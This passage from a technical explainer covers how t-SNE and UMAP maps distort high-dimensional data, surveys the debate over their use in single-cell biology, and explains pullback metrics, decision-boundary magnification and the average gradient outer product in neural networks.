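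where the sum runs over all points except i. Near points get a large share and distant points get almost nothing. The width σᵢ differs from point to point. t-SNE sets it so that the probabilities are as spread out as an even choice among a fixed number of neighbours. This number is the *perplexity*, and the user chooses it, often somewhere between 5 and 50. The program then averages p(j|i) and p(i|j) and divides by the number of points, which gives one value pᵢⱼ per pair.

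Next, t-SNE places the points in the plane and computes a second set of probabilities from their planar distances rᵢⱼ:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + rᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + rₖₗ²)⁻¹,

with the sum over all pairs. This curve falls off more slowly than the bell curve used in the full space, which lets moderately distant points drift further apart and relieves crowding.

Finally, the program moves the points in small steps to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets,

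Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ),

which is zero only when they agree. It stops when no small step helps. There are many such stopping points, so a different start can give a different map.

The divergence penalises some errors much more than others. If two points are close neighbours (p = 0.01) but the map puts them far apart (q = 0.001), the pair adds 0.023 to the total. If two points are distant (p = 0.001) but the map puts them close together (q = 0.01), the pair's own term is slightly negative. This error raises the total only because the q's must sum to 1, so a larger q for this pair leaves less for the others. t-SNE therefore tends to keep neighbours together but only weakly constrains how far apart other points end up.

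### What the formula discards

The map loses information about density first. Suppose one point has neighbours at distances 1 and 2, and another has neighbours at 10 and 20. With σ = 1 for the first point and σ = 10 for the second, their neighbour probabilities are identical, so a tight cluster and a loose one can appear the same size on the map.

The map also doesn't show how strong the clustering is. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies each exponential in the first formula by exp(−C/2σᵢ²). This factor cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction, so the probabilities and the map stay the same. For example, if points are 1 apart within a group and 3 apart between groups, adding 100 to every squared distance changes these distances to 10.05 and 10.44. t-SNE draws the same map even though the distance between groups is now only 4% larger than the distance within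 them, instead of three times as large.

Bergam and colleagues built an "impostor" of a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells. Its clusters were much weaker, but its t-SNE map was practically indistinguishable from the original's. The order of each cell's neighbours was the same in both datasets, and that order is what a reader can hope to recover from the map.

t-SNE ignores any constant added to every squared distance. This can remove noise, because independent noise in thousands of coordinates adds roughly the same amount to each squared distance. But the map looks the same whether t-SNE has uncovered strong clusters beneath noise or magnified a faint difference.

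t-SNE also tends to draw outliers too close to the other points, for a related reason. A point's probabilities p(j|i) sum to 1 however remote it is, so the map always pulls it towards other points. Bergam and colleagues prove that, for a large dataset, the gap in the map between one point and the rest can't exceed about 3.3 times the width of the rest (or 3.3 units, if the rest are less than one unit across). In practice they seldom saw a gap above 0.2 times that width. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the others, while PCA kept most of them apart.

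### How UMAP differs

UMAP, or uniform manifold approximation and projection, begins with a graph that links each point to its k nearest neighbours. It then moves points in the plane so that linked points attract each other and unlinked points repel each other. It doesn't normalise over all pairs as t-SNE does, which saves computation. *EmbedOR* (2025) points out that, as a side effect, UMAP repels a point just outside the list of k neighbours exactly as it repels the most distant point in the dataset.

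The two methods are otherwise more alike than their mathematics suggests. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review by 21 specialists, attributes the main difference to UMAP's stronger attraction, which produces more compact islands. How each method weights the links matters little. *Reviewer #2* (2025) likewise traces the difference to how UMAP places the points rather than to how it models their relationships.

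UMAP also loses density. In *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă (2026) drew 500 points from each of two round clouds, one ten times as wide as the other, and UMAP returned clusters of similar size and density. The data were already two-dimensional, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain the error.

### Four points that do not fit

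No method can map an embedding with more than two dimensions onto a plane without some distortion. For example, four points in three dimensions can each be at distance 1 from the other three, forming the corners of a regular tetrahedron. This is impossible in a plane. If A and B are at distance 1, only two spots are at distance 1 from both, one on each side of the line AB. The other two points would have to occupy these spots, which are 1.73 apart instead of 1.

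When four distinct points are drawn in the plane, the largest distance between them is at least √2 ≈ 1.41 times the smallest. The best drawing is a square, which achieves exactly this ratio. The bound holds because some three of the points always form an angle of at least 90°. If the four points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, its angles sum to 360°, so one of them is at least 90°. Otherwise, either three points lie on a line and the angle at the middle one is 180°, or one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three. In that last case, the three angles around the inner point sum to 360°, so one is at least 120°. Call the sides next to the wide angle a and b, and the side opposite it c. Then c² ≥ a² + b², which is at least twice the square of the smallest distance, so c is at least √2 times the smallest distance.

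A two-dimensional map distorts equidistant points more as their number grows. If n points on the map are at least 1 apart, discs of radius ½ around them don't overlap. If no two points are more than D apart, all these discs fit in a circle of radius D + ½ around any one of the points, so D is at least √n/2 − ½. For 10,000 equidistant points, the largest distance on the map is therefore at least 49 times the smallest. A 768-dimensional embedding can contain 769 equidistant points, and high-dimensional data are often nearly equidistant.

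A two-dimensional map can't always keep every neighbour without adding false ones. Suppose a cell has six neighbours, no two of which are neighbours of each other, and "neighbour" means "closer than r" on the map. If all six are closer than r to the cell, two of them must lie within 60° of each other as seen from it. Those two are then closer than r to each other, so they become neighbours on the map when they weren't in the data. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) proves that for nearly all possible neighbour graphs, the number of dimensions needed to preserve neighbours grows with the logarithm of the number of points. Real data have more structure than a typical graph, so you have to measure how many neighbours a given map gets wrong rather than infer it from the theorem.

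### The elephant dispute

In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on t-SNE and UMAP maps of gene activity with its 30 nearest in the full space. The average Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the Jaccard overlap, was consistently above 0.7, so a cell kept fewer than 14 of its 30 neighbours on average. Some of this loss occurred before the maps were made, because reducing the data to 50 principal components, a standard first step, also changed many cells' neighbours.

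The maps also preserved larger-scale relations poorly. Chari and Pachter ranked cell types by their distance from one another, and the rankings on the maps had a correlation of 0.4 or less with the true rankings. They also selected small groups of mouse embryo cells that were nearly equidistant from one another. The cells were close together in some groups and far apart in others, but a UMAP map scattered both kinds of group in the same way. The ratio of largest to smallest distance within these groups increased 4- to 200-fold.

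For their best-known argument, Chari and Pachter trained a network, Picasso, to arrange cells in any outline the user supplies while roughly preserving the distances between them. They then made elephant-shaped maps and scored them on how well the distances between cell types, and the spread within each type, matched the full space. These maps scored about as well as those from t-SNE and UMAP. Chari and Pachter concluded that such maps are arbitrary and "counter-productive" for exploring data.

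Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant's scores but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to keep. They added measures of neighbourhoods and cell types on the same three datasets, using ten neighbours per cell:

| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | Elephant and PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Planar neighbours predict the cell's type correctly | above 90% | below 62% |
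| Planar neighbours that are also neighbours in the full space | 15% to 40% | below 5% |

Lause and colleagues are right that the elephant is not equivalent to a t-SNE map. But their figures also support Chari and Pachter's complaint about individual neighbours, since at least six in ten neighbours on the map were wrong, though most of the wrong ones were cells of the same type. A map like this is decent evidence of a cell's type but poor evidence of which cells are most like it.

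A weakness of this defence is that the cell-type labels came from clustering the same data. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated the test on simulated cells whose true classes they knew, and got the same result. This shows that t-SNE and UMAP can find classes that exist, but not how often they produce false ones, because the simulation had classes built in. Lause and colleagues also report that cell types were much better separated on the maps than in the full space, and suspect that the full-space distances are at fault. They may be right, but the types would also look better separated if the maps exaggerated the clusters.

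The remaining disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Both sides warn against calculating anything from map coordinates. Lause and colleagues would still use the maps to form hypotheses, provided researchers then test those hypotheses in the full space, which seems reasonable.

### What people do with the maps

Many users skip the testing. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 136 papers on visual data analysis. t-SNE appeared in 75 and UMAP in 31, and 44% of the 136 papers gave no reason for their choice of method. Authors often used the two methods to compare cluster densities or the distances between clusters. In interviews with 12 users, several described the methods as "immune to criticism".

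Such misreadings can matter outside the laboratory. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) recalls that a project to sequence a million Americans' genomes was criticised for publishing a UMAP map coloured by self-reported race. The map's sharply separated clusters were an artefact of UMAP. De Bodt and colleagues illustrate the problem with 3,450 genomes from 26 populations. UMAP may place a child whose parents come from different continents inside one cluster rather than between two. PCA showed more continuous variation, although its first two components captured only 5.8% of it.

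Maps can break up continuous development in the same way. De Bodt and colleagues mapped 20,300 cells from lab-grown brain tissue of different ages. PHATE, a method designed to show gradual change, showed a path from young to old, whereas t-SNE and UMAP emphasised separate clusters. Across their four datasets, t-SNE preserved near neighbours best, while PCA and multidimensional scaling, which fits the distances between all pairs of points, best preserved the overall layout.

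### Checking a map

The choice of method depends on what the map is meant to show, so it helps to write that down first. t-SNE or UMAP is a sensible choice for finding near neighbours or candidate groups, while PCA or multidimensional scaling is better for comparing distances between groups. The best method for outliers is contested. Jeon and colleagues cite a user study in which t-SNE and UMAP worked best for spotting them, but given the fraud example, a map without outliers is not evidence that the data has none. The map also depends on how distance is measured in the full space, so that should be settled beforehand too. t-SNE and UMAP use Euclidean distance by default, so if the embedding can be stretched without changing the model's predictions, those distances are partly arbitrary, and so is the map.

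Two numbers measure how well the map preserves the structure of the full space. *Neighbour preservation* is the average share of a point's k nearest neighbours in the full space that are still among its k nearest on the map. Random placement gives about k/(n − 1), or 0.1% for ten neighbours among 10,000 points, so even 15% is far above chance. *Distance correlation*, as de Bodt and colleagues use the term, is the correlation between pairwise distances in the full space and on the map. Neither has an agreed threshold for a good map, so a PCA map of the same data is a useful comparison. If neighbour preservation is low, two further scores help to identify the type of error. As *ibUMAP* (2026) defines them, trustworthiness falls when the map puts distant points together, and continuity falls when it pulls neighbours apart.

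An average distortion score can hide a badly distorted region. Sankaran and colleagues' software draws an ellipse at each point to show how much the map stretches each direction there. Gunaratne, Kobourov and Miller (2026), in *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction*, use angles within triples of points to test whether the map arranges clusters faithfully. *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots* (2026) proposes a measure for the blank space between clusters, which scores for individual points miss.

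The next check is to rerun the map with several random seeds and with both small and large neighbourhoods. Chari and Pachter found cell populations that seemed to exist in only one experimental condition at one setting but disappeared at another. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) explains one cause. In its experiment, a new point moved smoothly between two overlapping clouds, but its place on the t-SNE map jumped abruptly partway. Such jumps can create false sub-clusters.

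A pattern in the map is suspect if it changes between runs of the mapping algorithm, but it may be false even if it appears in every run. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* reports that maps can be extremely stable while fitting noise. Rerunning the algorithm also can't show whether a retrained model would arrange the data differently, because the embedding stays the same.

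The last step is to look for each pattern in the full space:

| Pattern on the map | Check in the full space |
|---|---|
| Separate clusters | Compare distances within and between the groups |
| Two clusters side by side | Rank their average distance against that of every other pair of clusters |
| A tight or a loose cluster | Compute the average distance of its members from their mean |
| A ring | Use persistent homology, which finds loops that persist as one links points over growing distances |
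| A path | Check that an outside variable, such as the age of the sample, changes steadily between neighbouring points |

A check on a map has to be independent of it. Chari and Pachter note that two standard packages for single-cell data, Scanpy and Seurat, pass the same neighbour graph to the clustering program and the mapping program. Clusters that form separate islands on the map therefore don't confirm it. Labels from another source, such as a laboratory stain or a record of which drug each cell received, make a much stronger test.

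## Measuring how a network stretches and shrinks its inputs

Even an accurate map of an embedding shows only how the inputs are arranged, not how sensitive the network is to changes in them. Measuring that sensitivity requires the network's derivatives.

### The pullback metric at one input

The *pullback metric* at an input x is the matrix

g(x) = J(x)ᵀ J(x),

where J(x) is the Jacobian of the map from the input to some layer of the network. As before, vᵀ g(x) v is the squared length of a tiny step v. The name comes from carrying a distance at the layer back to the inputs. The procedure has five steps:

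1. Choose the layer at which to measure, which can be a hidden layer or the output.
2. Choose a distance there. Euclidean distance gives JᵀJ, and a Mahalanobis distance with matrix M gives JᵀMJ.
3. Compute J at the input of interest. Standard software does this by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer.
4. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of g. The eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the input space, and the square root of each eigenvalue is the factor by which the network stretches a small step in that direction. The network reacts strongly along directions with large eigenvalues and hardly at all along directions with eigenvalues near zero.
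5. Multiply all the stretch factors. The product, √(det g), is the *volume factor*, which measures how much the network magnifies a tiny region around x.

In the earlier example f(x1, x2) = (tanh(3·x1), x2), the eigenvectors are simply the two axes:

| Input | g | Stretch along x1 | Stretch along x2 | Volume factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | diag(9, 1) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| x1 = 0.5 | diag(0.29, 1) | 0.54 | 1 | 0.54 |
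| x1 = 1 | diag(0.0009, 1) | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |

The network is most sensitive to x1 at the first input and to x2 at the other two. It triples the area of a small patch around x1 = 0 and shrinks a patch of the same size around x1 = 1 to 3% of its area.

The volume factor alone can mislead, because a map can change distances while preserving volume. The linear map from (x1, x2) to (x1 + x2, x2), for example, has stretch factors of about 1.62 and 0.62, in two directions that lie between the axes. Their product, the volume factor, is exactly 1.

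### Directions of zero length, and steps that are not tiny

If a layer outputs fewer numbers than the input contains, some input directions must have length zero. For example, a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If a network turns it into 512 numbers, then at every photograph there are at least 2,560 independent directions in which a tiny change doesn't affect the embedding. The determinant of g is then zero, so one multiplies only the nonzero stretch factors to get a usable volume factor.

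Zero length at a point doesn't mean that the network never responds in that direction. The function f(x) = x² has slope zero at x = 0, so the metric there is zero, but a step from 0 to 1 changes the output by 1. The metric can also exaggerate. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, construct a family of functions with a low but very fast ripple. One member is

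f(x1, x2) = 0.1·cos(100·x1) + x2.

Changing x1 can't move the output by more than 0.2, but the ripple's slope reaches 10, so at most inputs the metric gives x1 far more weight than x2. A sensible check is to take steps of a realistic size along the eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues, and compare the actual change in the output with the change the metric predicts.

### Cost, and slices through image space

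The Jacobian has one row for each number in the chosen layer and one column for each number in the input. Automatic differentiation can compute it row by row, with one backward pass through the network per row. For many questions, the whole matrix is unnecessary. A single forward pass gives Jv, whose length measures how strongly the network reacts to a particular input change v.

The full metric is more demanding to compute. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, computed it for several image classifiers, the largest of which was the 34-layer ResNet-34. For ResNet-50 and deeper networks, computing the exact volume factor at a single image required more than 80 GB of memory, which was more than any one graphics processor had at the time. (Computing fewer rows at once should use less memory but take longer.) Very small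 stretch factors also cause numerical problems. In a network for handwritten digits with 784 pixels, the researchers warned that longer training could push the eigenvalues of g below 10⁻³²⁰, close to the smallest number the computer can store. They therefore computed the stretch factors directly as the singular values of J, without forming g, and added their logarithms.

Curvature, which depends on how the metric changes from place to place, is harder still to measure. With 784 inputs, a full description has about 31 billion independent entries, and Zavatone-Veth and colleagues did not try to compute it. They also withdrew curvature values they had reported for small networks in an earlier workshop paper, after finding that automatic differentiation had consistently overestimated them. When they checked their volume factors, they found no similar problem. A published claim about a network's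 curvature therefore deserves more suspicion than one about its volume factor.

Nobody can inspect a metric throughout a space of 3,072 dimensions, so the same researchers plotted the logarithm of the volume factor on slices of the space. A one-dimensional slice blends two images a and b as (1 − t)a + tb, with t running from 0 to 1. A two-dimensional slice blends three images in all proportions, which fills a triangle with one image at each corner. The volume factor at each blend still accounts for every direction in pixel space, not just those within the slice. The blends look like double exposures, so a slice partly shows the volume factor at inputs that the network will never receive in ordinary use.

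A slice can also make an input look farther from a class boundary than it is. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that, across several architectures and datasets, there are large subspaces in which the boundaries between predicted classes lie close to natural inputs. So an image that appears deep inside its class region in a slice through three images may be close to a boundary in a direction outside that slice.

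### Which metric the function determines

Changing the coordinates of a hidden layer also changes its metric. If one stores Dh in place of the embedding h and lets the next layer undo D, the Jacobian becomes DJ and the metric becomes

(DJ)ᵀ(DJ) = Jᵀ Dᵀ D J.

In the tanh example, setting D = diag(1, 10) changes the metric at x1 = 0 from diag(9, 1) to diag(9, 100). The direction of greatest sensitivity switches from x1 to x2, even though the model's predictions stay the same. A statement such as "this layer is most sensitive to gene A" can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

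Multiplying the layer's output by an invertible matrix D keeps directions of zero length at zero, because D can't turn a nonzero step into zero or the reverse. It also preserves the pattern of magnification if the layer has no more numbers than the input and J has full rank, because D then multiplies the volume factor by the same constant, |det D|, at every input. In a wider layer, the pattern may change. Suppose a single input x produces the two hidden numbers tanh(3x) and x. The volume factor is 3.16 at x = 0 and 1.00 at x = 1, with a clear peak at zero. Multiplying the second hidden number by 100 changes the two factors to 100.04 and 100.00, so the peak nearly disappears.

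No later layer can undo a change to the output, so the metric taken from the output is the same for every set of weights that computes the same function. This makes it the safest metric to report, but it still depends on how one measures distance between outputs. Consider a classifier with two classes that computes a score z and turns it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A common distance between probabilities, the Fisher information metric, measures how easily one could tell two predictions apart from samples. A small change dz in the score then has squared length p(1 − p)·dz², so the same change is about five times as long at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99. Under this metric, even a classifier whose score is a plain weighted sum of its inputs would appear to magnify the region around its decision boundary. Nayebi and Ganguli found magnification in the output probabilities in 2017, and Zavatone-Veth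 and colleagues consider it in some sense unavoidable in an accurate classifier.

The output metric depends on the function over the whole input space, but data usually cover only a thin part of it. This matters a good deal for biological data. Suppose two genes always have equal activity, x1 = x2. The functions x1 and 100·x1 − 99·x2 agree on every cell, yet their gradients are (1, 0) and (100, −99). Two models can therefore fit the data equally well and have very different metrics. The metrics still agree on changes that keep the two genes equal, which are the only changes found in the data. If a few known variables generate the inputs, such as the angle of an object in a picture, it is better to differentiate with respect to those variables. The metric is then a small matrix, and all its directions correspond to changes that can occur in the inputs.

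### Magnification near decision boundaries

Amari and Wu proposed in 1999 that support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, would improve if one deliberately enlarged the space near the decision boundary. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues tested whether ordinary training produces this enlargement in neural networks. They published the work in 2026 as *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?*

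They began with untrained networks. For a single hidden layer of n neurons, with each activation scaled by 1/√n, the metric is

g(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ φ′(zⱼ)² wⱼwⱼᵀ,

where wⱼ is the weight vector of neuron j, zⱼ is its total input, and φ′ is the slope of its activation function. Each neuron stretches space only along its own weight vector, and only where its activation is steep. If the weights are random draws from a bell curve and the number of neurons grows without limit, the weight vectors point equally in all directions. The metric is then symmetric around the origin, and the volume factor depends only on the input's distance from it. An untrained wide network therefore has a geometry, but one that reflects nothing about the task.

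Training broke this symmetry in every dataset that they tried:

| Data | Network | Volume factor after training |
|---|---|---|
| Points on either side of a wavy line | One hidden layer of 5, 20 or 250 neurons | Highest near the line, and a clear ridge along it in wide networks |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | One hidden layer of 2,000 neurons | Highest near the middle of the path between two digits |
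| Photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-34, 92% accurate on new images | Highest where several class regions meet |
| The same photographs without labels | ResNet-34 trained with the method Barlow Twins | Highest at the boundaries of a classifier fitted afterwards |
| The same photographs without labels | ResNet-34 trained with the method SimCLR | Lowest at such boundaries |

In deeper networks, the contrast between boundaries and class interiors grew from layer to layer. The comparisons within CIFAR-10 are the most convincing. The volume factor varied only slightly across a triangle of three correctly classified frog images, but in a triangle of plane images it rose at the boundary of a region the network misclassified as a ship. So the magnification follows the network's classifications, whether or not they are right. It also doesn't depend on the arbitrary coordinates of the last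 hidden layer, because that layer has 512 numbers, the images have 3,072, and the Jacobian was found to have full rank.

"Magnify" here means "enlarge relative to the surroundings". The volume factor at the photographs fell during training, so the boundary may stand out because the network shrank everything else. Most of the evidence also comes from blended images. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues partly addressed this limitation by computing the volume factor for artificial digits designed to be ambiguous, such as a shape between two numerals. The volume factor was higher on average for these than for clean digits, though the team describes this check as preliminary.

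The SimCLR result shows how much the second step of the procedure matters. SimCLR's training scales embeddings to length 1, so only their directions count, whereas Euclidean distance also depends on their lengths. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues suspect that Euclidean distance was the wrong choice and that a distance on the sphere would suit SimCLR better. They didn't test this, so SimCLR may really compress its boundaries.

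It is also unclear whether magnification helps a classifier. If a network stretches space too much, small changes to an input will change its output too much. Adversarial examples exploit this by altering an image slightly to change the predicted class. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* finds that networks with more curved boundaries tend to be more vulnerable to such attacks, and that training against them makes the boundaries straighter.

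### Comparing the metric across layers

The metrics of successive layers can show the order in which a network carries out the steps of a computation. Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, trained small networks to give yes-or-no answers about continuous inputs. In their main task the inputs are two angles, each given by its sine and cosine. An angle counts as "on" in one half of the circle and "off" in the other. The network has to combine the two on/off values by a logical rule such as AND, which requires both to be on.

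Brandon and colleagues differentiated with respect to the two angles, so each metric was a 2-by-2 matrix, which they summarised by its trace, the sum of the squared stretch factors. The hidden layer stretched space wherever either angle switched between on and off, while the output stretched it only where the final answer changed. Under AND, for example, turning the first angle on while the second was off did not change the answer, so the hidden layer stretched this step but the output did not. The network therefore first makes the angles discrete and then applies the rule.

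A metric from a hidden layer can reveal distinctions that the network draws and later discards. The output metric would be too narrow for a biologist who wants to know which differences between cells a model represents at any stage, even though it is the only metric that the network's input-output function determines.

The size of the starting weights also mattered. Brandon and colleagues withheld a square patch of angle pairs during training. Networks with small starting weights gave the right answers on that patch, and their first layer had learned to drop the irrelevant inputs. Networks with large starting weights failed on the patch, and their first layer still projected every input more or less at random. Both kinds of network fit the training data, but the geometry of the first layer helps to tell them apart.

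Two of the same researchers extended the method to networks that unfold in time. A recurrent neural network keeps an internal state x and updates it as inputs arrive, so its sensitivity to an input changes from moment to moment. Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, derive an equation for this sensitivity that runs alongside the network. The simplest case has one neuron, whose state obeys dx/dt = −x + u for a constant input u. If A is the derivative of the state with respect to u, then

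dA/dt = −A + 1, with A = 0 at the start,

so A = 1 − e⁻ᵗ and the metric is A². It is 0 at the start, when the state doesn't yet depend on the input, and reaches 0.40 at t = 1 and almost 1 later on.

In a full network, the sensitivity to an input can fall again. Pellegrino and Chadwick trained one on a standard neuroscience task in which the context determines which part of the input is relevant. Over the course of a trial, the network compressed the differences that didn't matter in that context. In a memory task, its geometry changed to retrieve different stored items at different moments. A single snapshot could therefore suggest that the network uses an input it is about to discard.

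### One matrix for the whole dataset

A separate matrix at each of 50,000 cells is too much to read. The *average gradient outer product* (AGOP) condenses them into one. For a model with output Jacobian J and n inputs,

AGOP = (1/n) Σᵢ J(xᵢ)ᵀ J(xᵢ).

The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is the average, over the data, of the pullback metrics taken from the output. If the model has a single output f, each term is ∇f ∇fᵀ, the outer product of the gradient with itself, hence the name. For a direction v of length 1, vᵀ AGOP v is the mean squared rate at which the output changes along v. The top eigenvector is the direction in which this rate is largest.

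In the tanh example, with half of the data at x1 = 0 and half at x1 = 1, AGOP is diag(4.5, 1). In the ripple example, with x1 spread evenly from −π to π, its diagonal entries are 50 for x1 and 1 for x2, even though a model that used x2 alone would be off by at most 0.1. Like any distance, AGOP depends on the units of the variables. Switching a height from metres to centimetres divides its diagonal entry by 10,000, so the variables need a common scale before their entries can be compared.

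### The neural feature ansatz

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that a trained network already contains this summary in its first layer. If W₁ is the first weight matrix, then W₁ᵀW₁ is the Mahalanobis matrix with which that layer compares inputs. The *neural feature ansatz* (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer) is now usually written as

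W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ AGOP^α

for some power α > 0. To raise AGOP to a power, one keeps its eigenvectors and raises its eigenvalues to that power. The ansatz also covers deeper layers, with derivatives taken with respect to the layer's own input. If it held exactly, one could interpret a deep network much as one interprets a linear model, by printing a matrix.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tables of data from many fields. The median correlation between the entries of the two matrices was above 0.85. In four tasks with photographs of faces, such as detecting a smile or a necktie, the correlation for the first layer was at least 0.97. However, for the 121 tables, they started the first layer's weights near zero and subtracted the starting weights before comparing the matrices. Both choices favour a match, and the researchers found lower correlations in networks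 that started with larger weights.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues' best demonstration uses a network that detects lipstick with 91% accuracy. The largest entries on AGOP's diagonal were at the eyes rather than the lips, which suggested that the network had learned an unintended shortcut. To test this, they replaced the lips in every test photograph with those of one person, and accuracy fell by less than 4 points. When they replaced the eyes instead, accuracy fell by 27 points, which confirmed the shortcut.

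### Recursive feature machines

AGOP needs only derivatives, so it works for models other than neural networks. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used it to teach a distance to a *kernel machine*, which predicts a new case from its similarity to each training example. They measured similarity as

K(x, z) = exp(−γ‖x − z‖_M), where ‖x − z‖_M² = (x − z)ᵀ M (x − z),

so the similarity depends on a Mahalanobis distance. Their algorithm, the *recursive feature machine*, repeats three steps:

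1. Fit the kernel machine with the current M, starting from the identity matrix.
2. Compute the AGOP of the fitted model over the training data.
3. Use this matrix, or a power of it, as the new M.

If a variable has little effect on the predictions, its weight in the distance falls, and the next model relies on it even less.

On the 121 tables, the method reached an average accuracy of 85.4%, against 79.4% for neural networks and 82.0% for random forests, the best of 179 older methods. The same kernel without a learned distance, with M fixed at the identity, scored 83.8%, so learning M accounts for only 1.6 points of the 6-point lead over neural networks. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gain of 1.4 points in a rerun.

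The recursive feature machine is a new form of metric learning that again makes the fitted distance explicit. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues point out that a smooth kernel of this type has one constant metric for the entire input space. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − z‖_M²/L), that metric is (2/L)·M. The predictions can still be nonlinear in the input, because they add up many similarities. The method's success suggests that a constant metric is good enough for many tabular datasets.

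Modular addition shows what the learned matrix can reveal. In addition modulo 61, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 60 + 3 is 2. Neural networks often "grok" this task, meaning they fit the training examples perfectly, fail on new ones for a long time, and then improve abruptly. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues found the same jump in recursive feature machines (*Emergence in non-neural models*, 2024). The model fitted its training data exactly at every round, but its accuracy on new sums was close to zero for the first several rounds and then rose quickly to 100%.

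Accuracy showed no sign of the coming jump, but the matrix M, and with it the learned distance, had been changing all along. M gradually developed diagonal stripes, in which each row of a block repeats the row above, shifted by one place. Such a block is called circulant, and its entries depend only on the difference between two numbers on the clock. The trained neural networks developed the same kind of stripes in both their weights and their AGOP.

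For multiplication, the matrix at first looked patternless. The stripes appeared when Mallinar and colleagues wrote each nonzero number as a power of 2 modulo 61 and sorted the numbers by exponent, also called the discrete logarithm. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents, so in this order multiplication becomes modular addition. A regular geometry can therefore look like noise when the variables are listed in the wrong order. The same problem could arise in studies of genes, because nobody knows the right order for them.

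The matrix's striped, circulant structure matters much more than its individual entries. When Mallinar and colleagues gave an ordinary kernel machine a random circulant matrix, it learned the task easily. Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained two versions of the algorithm on the same data and got two different circulant matrices, both of which solved the problem.

### When the ansatz fails

The ansatz now has a firmer theory and several counterexamples. Tansley and colleagues proved that it holds for linear networks with L layers if α = 1/L and adjacent layers are balanced, meaning that they scale the signal equally. Suppose each of three layers doubles a signal. The whole network multiplies it by 8, so AGOP is 64, while W₁ᵀW₁ is 4, the cube root of 64. If the layers instead multiply by 1, 2 and 4, AGOP is still 64 but W₁ᵀW₁ is 1. When the imbalance differs between directions, no single power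 of AGOP equals W₁ᵀW₁. Weight decay removes the imbalance over time, and Tansley and colleagues showed that W₁ᵀW₁ then approaches AGOP^(1/L), though more slowly in deeper networks.

Nonlinear networks can violate the ansatz even when they fit the data perfectly. Write [x]₊ for the ReLU function. Tansley and colleagues consider

f(x1, x2) = [x1]₊ + [x2]₊,

with inputs spread evenly over a square centred on zero. A network with two hidden neurons, one for each variable, computes f exactly. Its W₁ᵀW₁ is the identity matrix, which has no entries off the diagonal. The gradient is 1 or 0 in each variable, depending on its sign, and both entries are 1 for a quarter of the inputs. AGOP is therefore

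| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| x2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

and no positive power of this matrix is proportional to the identity. Now add a third neuron that computes [x1 + x2]₊ and has no effect on the output. W₁ᵀW₁ becomes exactly proportional to AGOP, with α = 1. The two networks compute the same function, and only the one with a useless neuron satisfies the ansatz. Weight decay would shrink the useless neuron away and so favour the network that violates it.

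Boix-Adsera and colleagues derived a replacement that has to hold. When training with weight decay of strength λ has converged, the gradient of the training objective with respect to each weight matrix W is zero. Multiplying this condition by Wᵀ and rearranging gives

WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ (∇ₕℓᵢ) h(xᵢ)ᵀ,

where h(xᵢ) is the layer's input for example i and ∇ₕℓᵢ is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to this input. In networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the right-hand side generally matched WᵀW better than AGOP did. For a class of kernels, they also showed that AGOP and a close variant of their formula differ only in how they weight pairs of examples, which helps to explain why the ansatz so often comes close. Their formula has a drawback too: it matches poorly for most of training and becomes accurate only near the end.

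They also built a case in which the ansatz fails almost completely. The target is 0.02·x1·x2 + x3·x4, and all but about one in 100,000 examples are the point (1, 1, 0, 0). The gradient there is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), so AGOP consists almost entirely of x1 and x2 terms, but fitting the rare examples requires much larger weights on x3 and x4. The cosine similarity between AGOP and W₁ᵀW₁ was below 0.068, compared with 0.994 for the new formula.

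The example is artificial, but the same problem can arise in real data. A gene that matters only in a rare type of cell will barely affect an average over all cells. There is also little reason to rely on the ansatz when one has the network, since one can compute both matrices. AGOP depends only on the function and the chosen data, whereas W₁ᵀW₁ describes one layer of one particular set of weights. Later layers may discard the directions that are large in W₁ᵀW₁.

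### What the average hides

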